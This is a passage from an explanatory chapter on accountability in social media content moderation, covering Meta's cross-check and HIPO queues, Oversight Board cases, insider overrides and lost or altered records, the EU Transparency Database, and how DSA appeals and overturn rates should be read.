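The Oversight Board examined HIPO in 2022 in a case about a news outlet's Facebook post reporting on the Taliban. An Urdu-speaking reviewer had found that the post broke the rules on dangerous organisations, and a second agreed when the outlet appealed in January. The outlet's page received two strikes, one of them severe. Meta's systems then placed the post in the HIPO queue, but the queue had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers, and none reached the post because its priority score was too low. Meta restored the post only after the Board selected the case, and then agreed that its rules had allowed the report.

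People had made both wrong decisions, so the case is not evidence of how accurate Meta's software is, but it shows that a system for finding mistakes can identify one and still fail to correct it. The Board thought it unlikely that Meta would have removed the post if the page had been on a cross-check list, as some other news outlets' pages were.

The Board asked Meta to assign more HIPO reviewers across languages and to consider whether the ranking should give more weight to news reporting. The Board cited its request about the ranking in a later decision, after Meta had removed artistic expression linked to political debate.

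### Knowing someone at the company

Some people get a decision changed by contacting an employee. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) describes how a journalist contacted Meta staff to get threats against her removed after the company's ordinary systems had failed to act. She was asking for content to be taken down, not for wrongly removed posts of her own to be restored.

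An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and a third post that used a sexual slur against her. Meta did not review the threats promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated her complaints to internal teams twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed only the post with the slur and gave the account a strike. After the second, it recognised the threats and permanently disabled the account, although the account did not yet have enough strikes for an automatic ban.

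The Board agreed with the ban but objected to how it came about, because someone in the same danger without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse. It was also concerned about appeals for users who lose their accounts. Even an inside contact may not be enough, since staff handling the first escalation dealt with the insult and missed the threats to her life.

Twitter had a similar arrangement. After buying the company, Elon Musk gave the journalist Bari Weiss access to its internal tools, and in December 2022 she published a screenshot from them. It showed a notice on the account Libs of TikTok that staff should not act without consulting a group that handled sensitive cases. According to Weiss, the group included the company's most senior executives. Like Meta's lists, the notice took decisions about a particular account away from ordinary moderators. It did not guarantee leniency,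 and Twitter still suspended the account several times that year.

Musk has also overridden a suspension himself. In July 2023, after the company suspended a commentator for posting images of child sexual exploitation, he announced on the platform that the company would delete the posts and restore the account. He named the rule involved but did not explain why the usual penalty should not apply, and users learned who made the decision only because he told them.

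Informal routes can be legitimate, such as when an employee spots a real emergency that the software has missed. But someone who takes bribes, for instance, can abuse the same access, and the outcome may look the same from outside.

### Which overrides leave a record?

People outside the company can rarely tell a post that an override kept up from one that no system ever flagged. Statements of reasons cover only restrictions, so if a technical correction or a cross-check reviewer keeps a post up without any restriction, the platform has no statement to send to the user or the Transparency Database.

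Meta's answers to the Board give some idea of what its own systems record:

| Override | What Meta evidently records | What outsiders have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Technical correction | The exception, and at least a count of the actions it blocks | The Board received a daily total but no names |
| Review of a listed account | The tag on the account, the outcome and the time taken | The Board received averages and a list without names |
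| Review of a ranked post | The outcome and the time taken | The Board received overturn rates |
| HIPO | The post's place in the queue and its priority | The Board learned why nobody had reviewed the Taliban report |
| Escalation by staff | Which posts the teams reviewed and what they decided | The Board learned the sequence after Meta referred the case |

These records would show much of what happened to a post, but they may not show why it received special treatment. To learn that, an investigator would need to know who put the account on a list, on what grounds and who approved it. In 2022, accounts were often listed without approval. An entry should also have an end date. Meta told the Board that most tags expired after a year, but those for politicians and government bodies had no default expiry. It later said that it checked some of these accounts, including those of former officials,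 only every three years.

For escalations, the record would also need to show who asked for the review. The public database can't show this because its source field has no option for a complaint that came through an employee's friend.

Users in the EU may be able to find out whether they are on a list. Mekić used his right to a copy of his personal data to obtain the labels that X had attached to his account, and a cross-check tag is also information about an account's owner. Meta could argue that disclosure would help attackers, as X did without much success. But this right covers only a person's own data, so the journalist in the June 2026 case could not have used it to find out whether the account threatening her had special protection.

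## Who can change, delete or lose the record?

A record of who approved an override is useful only if it is accurate and still exists when someone needs it. A platform's own staff are usually best placed to tamper with its records, because they run the systems that store them. But some of the best-documented record-keeping failures involved no tampering.

A record can fail a later investigator in six ways:

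- somebody alters it
- somebody deletes it
- nobody writes it
- it is false when written
- somebody writes it late
- its keeper loses or withholds it

In some cases the public evidence is an admission or an official finding, but in others it is only a former employee's account.

### Altered comments and vanishing chats

In November 2016 Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, secretly edited users' comments. Reddit had just closed a forum about "pizzagate", a false story about child trafficking by prominent Democrats. Users of The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, responded by insulting Huffman. He replaced his username in their comments with the names of the forum's leaders, so the insults seemed aimed at them. He told the Washington Post that he had meant to change everything back after a few hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reddit's CEO regrets trolling Trump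 supporters by secretly editing their posts*. The edits broke Reddit's policy for employees.

Huffman admitted making the edits and apologized for "compromising the trust you all have in Reddit" (Ingram, *Reddit Is Fighting the Same Kind of War That Twitter Is*, 2016). Gizmodo Australia reported that any engineer with access to the site's live data could have made the same edits. Huffman had made silent edits before. In 2009 he changed a slur to "fog", and he had also corrected typos in titles when users asked. After Huffman's admission, Reddit cut back its engineers' power to edit posts, according to Silicon Republic's *Reddit to take aggressive stance against ‘toxic’ users after Donald Trump win* (2016).

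Huffman changed comments, not a moderation log, but anyone investigating a removal needs both. If software had removed one of the altered comments for harassing a moderator, the log entry could have described the comment accurately and still attributed Huffman's words to the user. A hash taken at the time of removal would have matched the altered text, so only a copy or hash made when the comment was posted would have revealed the change.

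People can also alter a record temporarily. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. One respondent described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then restored it after the audit. This is a single anonymous account, but it shows how auditors can be misled if they check a system only once. Copies taken before, during and after the audit would have shown the changes.

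A record can be lost because deletion is the default setting. In March 2023 James Donato, a federal judge in California, found that Google had failed to preserve employees' internal chats for a lawsuit by Epic Games and others over its app store. Many chats disappeared after 24 hours unless somebody turned history on, and Google had let employees decide which ones to keep. Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps. At the trial that December, Donato told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. A content removal log that expires automatically can be lost in the same way if nobody pauses deletion when a dispute begins.

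### Events that nobody logged

Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2022 that Twitter gave its engineers access to the production environment. He also quoted a senior engineer as telling him that the company "doesn't really have centralized logging", according to Whistleblower Network News. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported him as saying that, as a result, when Twitter learned that an employee might be working for a foreign government, it struggled to see what that person was doing or which information they had opened.

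These are allegations, and the remark about central logging is second-hand. Even if it is accurate, individual systems at Twitter may have kept their own logs. S&P Global reported that Twitter had earlier called Zatko's claims "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies". Zatko said in prepared testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had repeatedly reported security failures to Twitter's leaders before going to government agencies.

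Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, made a similar allegation in a 2025 lawsuit against Meta. He said that 1,500 engineers could reach users' personal data without leaving a trace, according to a summary in Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025). WhatsApp said that he had been a lower-level engineering manager, not its head of security, and that the US Department of Labor had dismissed his complaint. Bloomberg Law received emails in which Meta employees called him head of security, according to its article *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*.

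A federal judge dismissed the suit on 23 March 2026 but left Baig free to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of securities rules, which his retaliation claim required. The ruling did not settle whether engineers could look at data without being detected.

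Both men worried about people reading data, which a log of changes would miss. For example, an employee could look up a classifier's threshold and pass it to a spammer without changing anything. To catch this, a platform has to log who views sensitive settings and accounts as well as who edits them.

Protecting a log's existing entries doesn't reveal whether any are missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. Digital signatures can show that nobody has changed the agent's log, but not that the agent logged every email. To test that, an auditor compares the log with a record the agent doesn't write, such as the mail server's list of deliveries, and looks for emails that appear in only one of them.

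To check a platform's log of removals, an auditor could take a sample of the notices users received and look for the matching log entries, then take a sample of log entries and ask the affected users what happened. Neither check would find a removal that the platform had left out of the log and also hidden from the user. X, for example, hid from Danny Mekić that it had restricted his account.

### Entries that were never true

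Some entries in the Transparency Database cannot be right. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined 1.58 billion moderation decisions by eight platforms around the 2024 European elections. On 10 May 2024 TikTok submitted 12,010 statements, about 0.1% of its total that day, that dated a restriction to before the user had posted the content. Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn made the same mistake. X reported 99% of its recent decisions as purely manual, with no delay between posting and restriction. Most of these decisions concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which people would struggle to find so quickly at that scale.

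Software could catch an impossible date when the platform submits the entry. The European Commission's current specification requires that a restriction not end before it starts, but it has no similar rule against dating a post after its restriction began. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) read 25 real statements from 25 platforms, most of them submitted on a single day. One dated the content to the day after the restriction began, though a difference in time zones might explain that.

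One platform admitted in its statement that it didn't know the date of the content and had copied the date of the decision so that the upload would go through. Another filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". A third described a terminated account as suspended, and named its own initiative as the source while citing a report of a violation. Twenty-five statements are far too few to estimate how common such entries are, but they show that making a field compulsory can lead platforms to enter false information or none at all.

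More elaborate checks on a record's form would not solve the problem. Brandes took an invented record of a split decision by reviewers and changed the dissenting vote to agreement. The false version was complete and consistent, so it passed all four of his automated checks. Only a separate log of the original votes would have exposed it.

Staff can also create a false record by misusing an authorised tool. In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported on Meta's Online Operations system, known as "OOps", which employees used to help people they knew recover lost accounts. Over the previous year, Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors for improperly taking over accounts, including contracted security guards who had access to the tool, according to the Journal's article as reprinted by Circuit Magazine. Some had allegedly taken thousands of dollars in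 bribes from hackers.

The bribery claims came from documents and unnamed people, not from a court. If they are true, an entry in the tool could have recorded the correct employee, account and time but a false reason for stepping in. Checking the reasons would also have been a large job. The system handled about 50,270 tasks in 2020, or almost 140 a day, up from 22,000 three years earlier, according to TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts*. An independent reviewer could ask the account's original owner whether they had requested help.

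### Late entries and a lost rule

A late entry may still be accurate, but a reader cannot easily tell whether it gives the original reason or one found afterwards. Brandes draws a comparison with American administrative law, where a court judges an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may expand on those grounds later but may not add new ones. X's letter to Mekić in January 2024 shows why timing matters, because X identified the post behind the restriction about three months after imposing it, when the two sides were already in dispute.

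A whole group of companies can be late in reporting. Most online platforms have had to send statements to the Transparency Database since 17 February 2024. On 24 June of that year, Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said that only one platform was submitting them, according to Nordot's *Companies see backlog in DSA transparency database*. He apparently meant the newly covered platforms, because the largest ones had been submitting since 2023. The companies may not have caused all of the delay, because a platform cannot submit statements until its national regulator has helped set up its access. Hundreds of platforms now submit them.

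The clearest case of a lost record involves part of Facebook's own content rules. The company banned support for people it considered dangerous, including Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdish armed group PKK. In 2017 it wrote internal guidance that allowed users to discuss the conditions in which such people were imprisoned. Facebook later told the Oversight Board that this guidance was "inadvertently not transferred" to a new review system in 2018.

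The guidance was still missing three years later, when Instagram removed a post that encouraged people to discuss Öcalan's solitary confinement. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, and Facebook found the guidance only after the Board had selected the case. Facebook then restored the post, and in July 2021 the Board confirmed that the company's rules had allowed it all along.

Facebook told the Board that it was not "technically feasible" to work out how many other posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. The company had never shared the guidance with its policy team, which may help explain why nobody noticed the loss. A spokeswoman would not tell Reuters (2021) how it had happened. The company later restored the guidance, according to Engadget's *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago*.

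A log of these removals could have shown no errors, because each entry would have named the rule the reviewer saw, and the reviewer might have applied that rule correctly. An investigator would have needed a dated history of the rules, including internal exceptions, to spot the mistake. The company would also have needed a way to search removed posts for discussions of imprisonment so that it could find the other users affected.

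A company can also refuse to show a record it has. Meta gave the Oversight Board a list of cross-check accounts without names, and X blacked out much of Mekić's Guano log until a court ordered otherwise. Platforms sometimes withhold the disputed post itself from the bodies that hear appeals.

### The Transparency Database by the same test

Control of the Transparency Database is divided. Platforms write the entries and the Commission stores them, so a platform cannot quietly revise its public history, and the Commission has little reason to make a platform look better. All six failures are still possible:

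| Failure | How it could happen | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | A data-quality check by the Commission changes an entry | A copy that someone downloaded earlier |
| Deleted | The Commission takes out an entry that contains personal data | A copy that someone downloaded earlier |
| Never written | A platform submits nothing, or ignores an error message | A user's notice with no matching entry |
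| False when written | A platform enters a wrong date or ground | The post, the internal log or a contradiction within the entry |
| Written late | A platform submits weeks after the decision | The database's time of receipt |
| Lost or withheld | The Commission moves old files to internal storage | A copy kept outside the Commission |

Entries can go missing by accident. Platforms can submit up to 100 statements at once, and if one is invalid the database rejects the whole batch. The European Commission tells platforms to watch for the error message and send the batch again. If a platform's software ignored the message, up to 99 valid statements would be missing along with the faulty one. Each platform identifies itself with a secret code, and anyone who obtained it could file false statements in the platform's name.

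The platform that wrongly removed the photograph of the bombed market could only try to submit a second entry, because platforms have no documented way to amend or withdraw one. If it reused the identifier "RM-20260303-0417", the database would reject the new version and return the old one. A new identifier would work, but the database would then count one removal twice. This makes it as hard for a platform to correct a mistake openly as to cover it up. It would be better to let the platform add a correction that points to the original entry, and keep both visible.

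The European Commission can change the database's contents. According to its answers to common questions, some of its routine consistency checks "might affect the content of the database", and it directs users to an Announcements page for past and future measures. It also checks for personal data and asks the public to report any it misses. An announcement may explain why a day's total has fallen, but researchers will need an older copy of the database to find out which entries changed.

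When the Commission made large changes to the categories and keywords in July 2025, it kept earlier entries under their old labels and published a table matching the old labels to the new ones. For example, "Scope of platform service" became "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Researchers have to convert the labels before they compare periods, but they can still see which labels the platforms originally chose.

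The public can see less of each entry as it ages. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), an entry stays in the online search for 180 days. The daily file that contains it can be downloaded for 540 days and then goes into cold storage, an internal archive. A public dashboard shows totals for the last five years. The entry for the market photograph would therefore disappear from the search at the end of August 2026 and from the downloads in late August 2027. After that, the public could see how many posts the platform had removed but could not examine this removal.

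Five hundred and forty days is short for both legal disputes and research. Mekić's dispute took about two and a half years to reach the appeal ruling. If the European Commission followed its policy, it removed the file with TikTok's impossible dates from the download page around the beginning of November 2025, about five months before *When Transparency Falls Short* appeared. However, the Commission's pages are inconsistent about the period, and its *Explore Data Overview* gives five years for downloadable files. Researchers who expect to need an entry later would be wise to save their own copy.

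### What a checksum can prove

Each daily file comes with a second file that contains its SHA-1 checksum, a type of hash. After downloading both, a user runs a program that computes the daily file's hash and prints "OK" if it matches the published one. If the connection dropped and part of the data is missing, the hashes will almost certainly differ.

Suppose someone at the Commission removes 50 entries from an old file and publishes a new checksum. Anyone who later downloads both files and runs the check will still see "OK". The check shows that the user received the file the Commission offers today, but it cannot show whether that file is the same as the one offered last year.

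A researcher who had saved last year's checksum would notice that it no longer matched. But a mismatch doesn't prove that anybody tampered with the entries, because compressing the same data again can also change the checksum. To find out what had changed, the researcher would need last year's file. If the Commission had the only copy, the researcher would have to trust the Commission's account of what changed.

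In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI demonstrated a weakness in SHA-1 by producing two different documents with the same hash. Their method requires someone to prepare both versions in advance, so an attacker cannot use it to forge a replacement for an arbitrary file. Switching to a stronger hash would not fix the larger problem, which is that the Commission publishes both the file and its only official fingerprint. The usual remedy is for independent parties to keep the fingerprints.

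### How Wikipedia logs its administrators

On Wikipedia, the public can see much more clearly who removed what. When an administrator (a volunteer with extra powers) deletes a page, blocks a user or protects an article from editing, the software records the administrator's username, the time and usually a reason in a public log. Ordinary edits stay in each page's public history. If an administrator reworded somebody's comment, as Huffman did on Reddit, readers could compare the two versions and see who made the change.

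Even automated removals leave this kind of record on the English-language Wikipedia. A program called ClueBot NG uses machine learning to find vandalism and undo it. Each reversal appears in the page's history under the program's name, with a link for reporting a mistake. The removed text normally remains in the history, so readers can judge the program's decision directly, which they can't do with an entry in the Transparency Database.

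Some material, such as a private person's home address, is too harmful to leave in a public history. Administrators can hide a version of a page from the public, although other administrators can still read it. For the most sensitive cases, a small group called oversighters can hide material from administrators too. The software records this in a log that only oversighters and a few other trusted users can see, so colleagues can still check the decision even though the public can't.

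An administrator can log a vague or misleading reason, and the public logs do not show which administrators have read a deleted page. The people who run the servers could, in principle, change the stored data directly, but this would be hard to do unnoticed because the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, regularly publishes downloadable copies of the public pages and logs.

Commercial platforms could adopt the restricted log but not the whole arrangement. They remove far more material, and a public archive of removed posts would keep abusive images and private information in circulation. The restricted log could record every deletion or change that staff made to the main log. If different staff controlled it, no employee acting alone could alter a record without leaving a trace.

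### Permanent logs and the duty to delete

A log that nobody can erase conflicts with privacy law. Article 5 of the GDPR allows organisations to keep data that identifies people only for as long as they need it. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs it for its original purpose. A removal log contains a lot of data that identifies people, and some of it amounts to accusing them of wrongdoing.

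The user who posted the market photograph has good reasons to want the entry deleted. It links them to support for terrorism because a classifier misread a condemnation. But the entry is also the best evidence that the classifier made a mistake. If the platform erases it completely, an auditor will find one fewer error, and the user will have less proof if it turns out that they lost work because of the restriction.

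The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. Under Article 18, a user who needs the data for a claim can ask the organisation to keep it but stop using it for most other purposes. The platform could then keep the evidence without letting a false label affect the user's account.

The law does not set a single retention period for moderation logs, so platforms have to justify their own. Some may respond by recording less. In *Accountability Capture*, ten respondents named privacy and consent rules as a barrier to automatic record-keeping. This reason may reflect proper restraint or be a convenient excuse, and the survey doesn't show which. A platform that never records the score behind a removal has less data to protect but cannot explain the removal.

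A more careful approach is to delete the record in stages. The platform could erase the post first, then the link to the user's account, and keep the rule, model version, score and outcome for longer. It would have to check that the remaining details could not identify the user, since an exact time and an unusual rule might be enough.

Lawful erasure can look just like tampering to an outsider, because in both cases an entry disappears and a saved checksum no longer matches. A platform can mark a lawful erasure by replacing the entry with a short note that gives the date, the legal ground and the role of the person who approved the deletion. The note must not repeat the erased information. Someone independent also has to check a sample of the requests behind these notes, because an employee could hide a bad decision by falsely claiming that a user had asked for the record to be deleted.

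## What happens when a removal is appealed?

In the invented example, the user who posted the market photograph appealed, and a reviewer restored the post six days after the software removed it. An appeal like this brings in somebody who knows what the post meant, information that no log of the software's actions can supply. Appeals also produce widely quoted but easily misread figures about moderation mistakes.

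### From complaint to court

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms, except small ones, to run a free complaints system and to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. People can complain if a platform has restricted their posts or account, or if they reported a post that the platform left up. The platform must answer with reasons and must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

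That last rule clearly excludes software that receives a complaint, runs the classifier again and sends a refusal. But the article does not specify how closely a person must review the case. Somebody who reads the complaint and opens the post meets the requirement, but a platform might argue that somebody who approves fifty suggested refusals with one click does too.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an out-of-court body, a private organisation that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. Users don't have to complain to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a complex case. The platform pays most of the cost, and the user pays little or nothing. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the decision isn't binding on either of them.

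Users of Meta's platforms can also ask the Oversight Board to take their case. The Board operates outside the DSA and picks very few cases. Users of Meta's and other platforms can also go to court, as Danny Mekić did.

| Route | Who decides | Evidence available | Does the decision bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | The platform | Whatever the platform has kept | Yes, since it is the platform's own decision |
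| Out-of-court dispute body | Outside reviewers | What the user and the platform send | No |
| Oversight Board (Meta only) | Board members | What the user and Meta send, plus the Board's own research | Yes for an individual post, no for general recommendations |
| Court | A judge | What the parties submit or the judge orders them to produce | Yes |

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Users choose which decisions to contest, so this figure is not an estimate of the error rate across all moderation decisions.

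Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are wrong. Users appeal half of the wrongful removals, which makes 50 appeals, and 5% of the 900 correct ones, which adds 45. A reviewer who makes no mistakes then reverses 50 of the 95 decisions. The overturn rate is 53%, though only 10% of the removals were wrong.

In general, if *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong removals that users appeal and *b* the share of right ones that they appeal, a perfect reviewer produces:

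overturn rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

The result depends heavily on *a* and *b*. Platforms rarely know these values, because estimating them requires knowing which removals were wrong. The table keeps *a* at 50% and varies the other numbers.

| Wrong removals | Right removals appealed | Reviewer | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Perfect | 85% |
| 10% | 5% | Perfect | 53% |
| 10% | 20% | Perfect | 22% |
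| 1% | 0.45% | Perfect | 53% |
| 10% | 5% | Misses 40% of the wrongful removals | 32% |

A platform that gets one removal in ten wrong could therefore report an overturn rate of 22% or 85%, depending on how many people with weak cases appeal. A platform that makes a tenth as many mistakes could report the same 53%. A rate of 32%, close to the Commission's figure, could come from reviewers who side with the software too often. A falling overturn rate may mean that the software has improved, that reviewers defer to it more, or that the appeal button has become easier to find.

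A reversal doesn't always correct a mistake. The user may have supplied new evidence, such as proof of owning a page, or the reviewer may have been lenient.

The Commission's total still gives a rough minimum for the number of mistakes. If most of the 50 million reversals corrected mistakes, platforms made at least tens of millions, plus a possibly large number that nobody contested. In September 2026, the Transparency Database was receiving about 21 million statements a day, and at that rate platforms would record 165 million decisions in about eight days. The two figures may not cover exactly the same platforms and decisions, but users evidently contest only a small fraction of decisions. To estimate an error rate, a platform has to re-examine a random sample that includes uncontested decisions, as Meta does for its precision figures.

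### A cartoon that kept coming down

An appeal can succeed without fixing the cause of the mistake. Meta wrongly added a political cartoon about police brutality in Colombia to a Media Matching Service bank, one of the company's stores of banned images, and its software then removed copies across the platform. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* reports that 215 users appealed and 98% of the appeals succeeded. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until one user's case reached the Oversight Board, which ruled on it in 2022.

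About 211 appeals were therefore decided correctly, and each restored one post. Those decisions did not update the bank, so the software could keep removing the same image from other people's pages.

In this case, the overturn rate approximated the error rate. All the appeals concerned the same image, so it hardly mattered which users appealed, although their captions may have differed.

Meta could have spotted the pattern early. Suppose reviewers mistakenly restore one in ten posts that break the rules, and they decide independently. If the cartoon had belonged in the bank, the chance that the first five appeals would all succeed would have been 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Five successful appeals would therefore have been ample reason to check the bank. This check works only if each removal's log entry identifies the banked image that matched and somebody responsible for the bank receives the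 count of reversals.

Meta has since described an automatic pause that stops enforcement when a banked item suddenly matches a large number of posts. This would not necessarily catch a case like this one, because a wrongly banked cartoon that spreads slowly could lose every appeal without triggering the pause. The Board asked Meta to publish the banks' error rates for each content policy, which would at least show under which policies such entries are common.

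When a classifier makes the mistake, the platform can't correct it by deleting a single entry. Restoring the market photograph would not help the next person who posted a similar one. The platform could add the reversed decision to the examples it uses to train and test the model, but one more example among millions may not change the score. The platform may need to find other removals with similar text and review them together.

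### Do reviewers judge independently of the software?

A reviewer who sees the software's verdict before looking at a post may give that verdict too much weight, which psychologists call automation bias. If this bias is common, human review of appeals adds much less protection than it seems to. Public evidence on how common it is in content moderation is limited and indirect.

Some of the evidence is reassuring because it suggests that reviewers can overrule software, at least when a mistake is clear or when they have time and expertise. The people who handled the cartoon appeals disagreed with the matching software almost every time, and in some months Meta's cross-check reviewers rejected most of the flags they saw.

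Outside reviewers at Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body under Article 21, overturned about half of the removals they were able to examine. If many of the affected users had already lost an internal complaint, the platforms' own reviewers had often upheld decisions that outsiders considered wrong. Those reviewers may have deferred to the software, but they may also have worked too hastily or read the rules differently. The overturn rate may also reflect which cases got that far, since people with strong cases are more likely to persist.

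The speed of a refusal can also help show whether anyone read the appeal. A very fast refusal would be strong evidence that nobody had, while a slow one would prove little. The same applies to the exact times that X withheld from Mekić. In public comments to the Oversight Board on its June 2026 account-ban case, people complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, but the Board treated these reports as anecdotal.

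A platform could directly measure how much reviewers defer to software by mixing posts that several experts agree are harmless into the normal queue and telling half of the reviewers, chosen at random, that software had flagged them. If reviewers upheld removal for 30% of the posts with a flag and 10% of the same posts without one, the flag would have caused 20 extra wrongful removals for every 100 harmless posts shown with it.

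Outside auditors could look for similar signs if the log recorded whether a reviewer saw the software's verdict, when the reviewer opened the post and when they made their decision.

A similar problem arises when language models do the reviewing. In the cross-check example, a wrongly flagged post had only a 1% chance of coming down because it went to two independent reviewers who were each wrong 10% of the time. If one language model did both reviews with the same information, that chance would stay close to 10%. If the second review came from a different model trained on the same labelled examples, the chance would probably fall between 1% and 10%.

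### Appeals against account bans

The Oversight Board used its June 2026 case, about the Instagram account that threatened a journalist, to examine how Meta bans accounts in general. It received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others said that they could not appeal at all, or had lost their accounts after strangers broke into them. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments can't show how often bans are wrong.

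Meta can ban an account for a single violation it considers egregious or for reaching a limit on strikes, which are penalty points for individual violations. The Oversight Board found the published rules hard to follow and in places contradictory. According to one Meta page, a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, but according to another, the threshold is ten.

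Instagram also has few penalties short of a ban. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking content rules and only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature open to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. The first penalty many users notice may therefore be a permanent ban, which makes a working appeal more important.

The Board concluded that an appeal is ineffective if a company runs the decision through the same automated process again. It wanted users to be able to explain their case in writing, and it wanted companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases. It also suggested labels that would let users claim an exception, such as news reporting or satire.

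Several of the Board's other principles concern records. Banned users should still be able to see and download their past violations, the reasons for the ban and the progress of an appeal. They should also be told whether a government asked for the review and what part automation played. The company could not later change a downloaded copy, so the user would have it as evidence.

Meta had referred the case itself and answered all of the Board's questions. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations for Meta to accept or refuse, unlike in the cross-check opinion. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell gives Meta credit for an AI support assistant it launched earlier in 2026, writing that it makes it easier for users to see why Meta removed something,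 what they can do about it and what happens next.

That may help people who can't find the appeal form, but it doesn't explain who or what decides the appeal. Meta said in March that people make the final decision on appeals against account bans. Reports of instant refusals are hard to reconcile with this, unless Meta's systems reject some appeals as ineligible before they reach a person. Logs of when staff opened each appeal could resolve the question.

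Complaints continued after the ruling. In July, InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) relayed New York Times reporting on an English-teaching page with almost a million followers, which Meta had banned for alleged fraud, and a Juneteenth project's account with more than 500,000. Meta reportedly did not identify any post that broke the rules and rejected the appeals without offering further review.

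The Board cannot yet help people in this position because it has no authority to accept users' appeals about whole accounts. In the EU, they can turn to a dispute body.

### Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe is a certified dispute body in Dublin that began accepting cases in November 2024. It was set up with the help of a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which administers the board that Meta created and funded (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*). The centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube.

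Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes how a dispute proceeds:

1. The user fills in a free online form.
2. The Centre checks that it has enough information and that the dispute falls within its scope.
3. It asks the platform for the disputed post. For a suspended account, it asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules.
4. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision, a ruling for the user made because the platform did not supply the content. If the post is still online, reviewers may use the user's link instead.
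5. If reviewers can see the content, they decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account, and inform both sides.

Judging platforms by their own policies covers nearly all their moderation decisions. The European Commission reports that 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and did not concern content reported as illegal. But the Centre excludes cases about child sexual abuse material and hacked accounts, both of which came up repeatedly in the comments to the Oversight Board. Users with such cases need another dispute body or a court.

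During the year, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 7,378 of them (72%), it made a default decision because it had not received the content. It examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) and upheld it in 1,193.

If someone counted the default decisions as ordinary victories, users would have won 88% of the time. That figure would be useless as a measure of moderation quality, since nobody had looked at most of the posts. Even the 59% says little about removals, because most of the content that the Centre examined was content that platforms had left up:

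| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The results for removals also varied by policy. Reviewers overturned 65 of 100 removals under rules on restricted goods and services, and 111 of 229 under rules on nudity and sexual activity. Under the rules on dangerous organisations, which the software in the market example applied, they overturned 22 of 36. That sample is too small to show much, but the result is consistent with software's difficulty in telling praise from reporting or condemnation.

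Some cases ended well for the user. A Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta restored it in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. In another case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user over a post that the Centre found was not hate speech. TikTok told the Centre it had carried out the decision.

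Platforms often don't tell the Centre whether they carried out its decisions. Three civil society groups brought cases over suspected hate speech. The Centre communicated more than 1,000 decisions in these cases but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Platforms had rejected the rest or not replied. The Centre's decisions alone therefore don't show what happened to the posts.

### When the platform sends nothing

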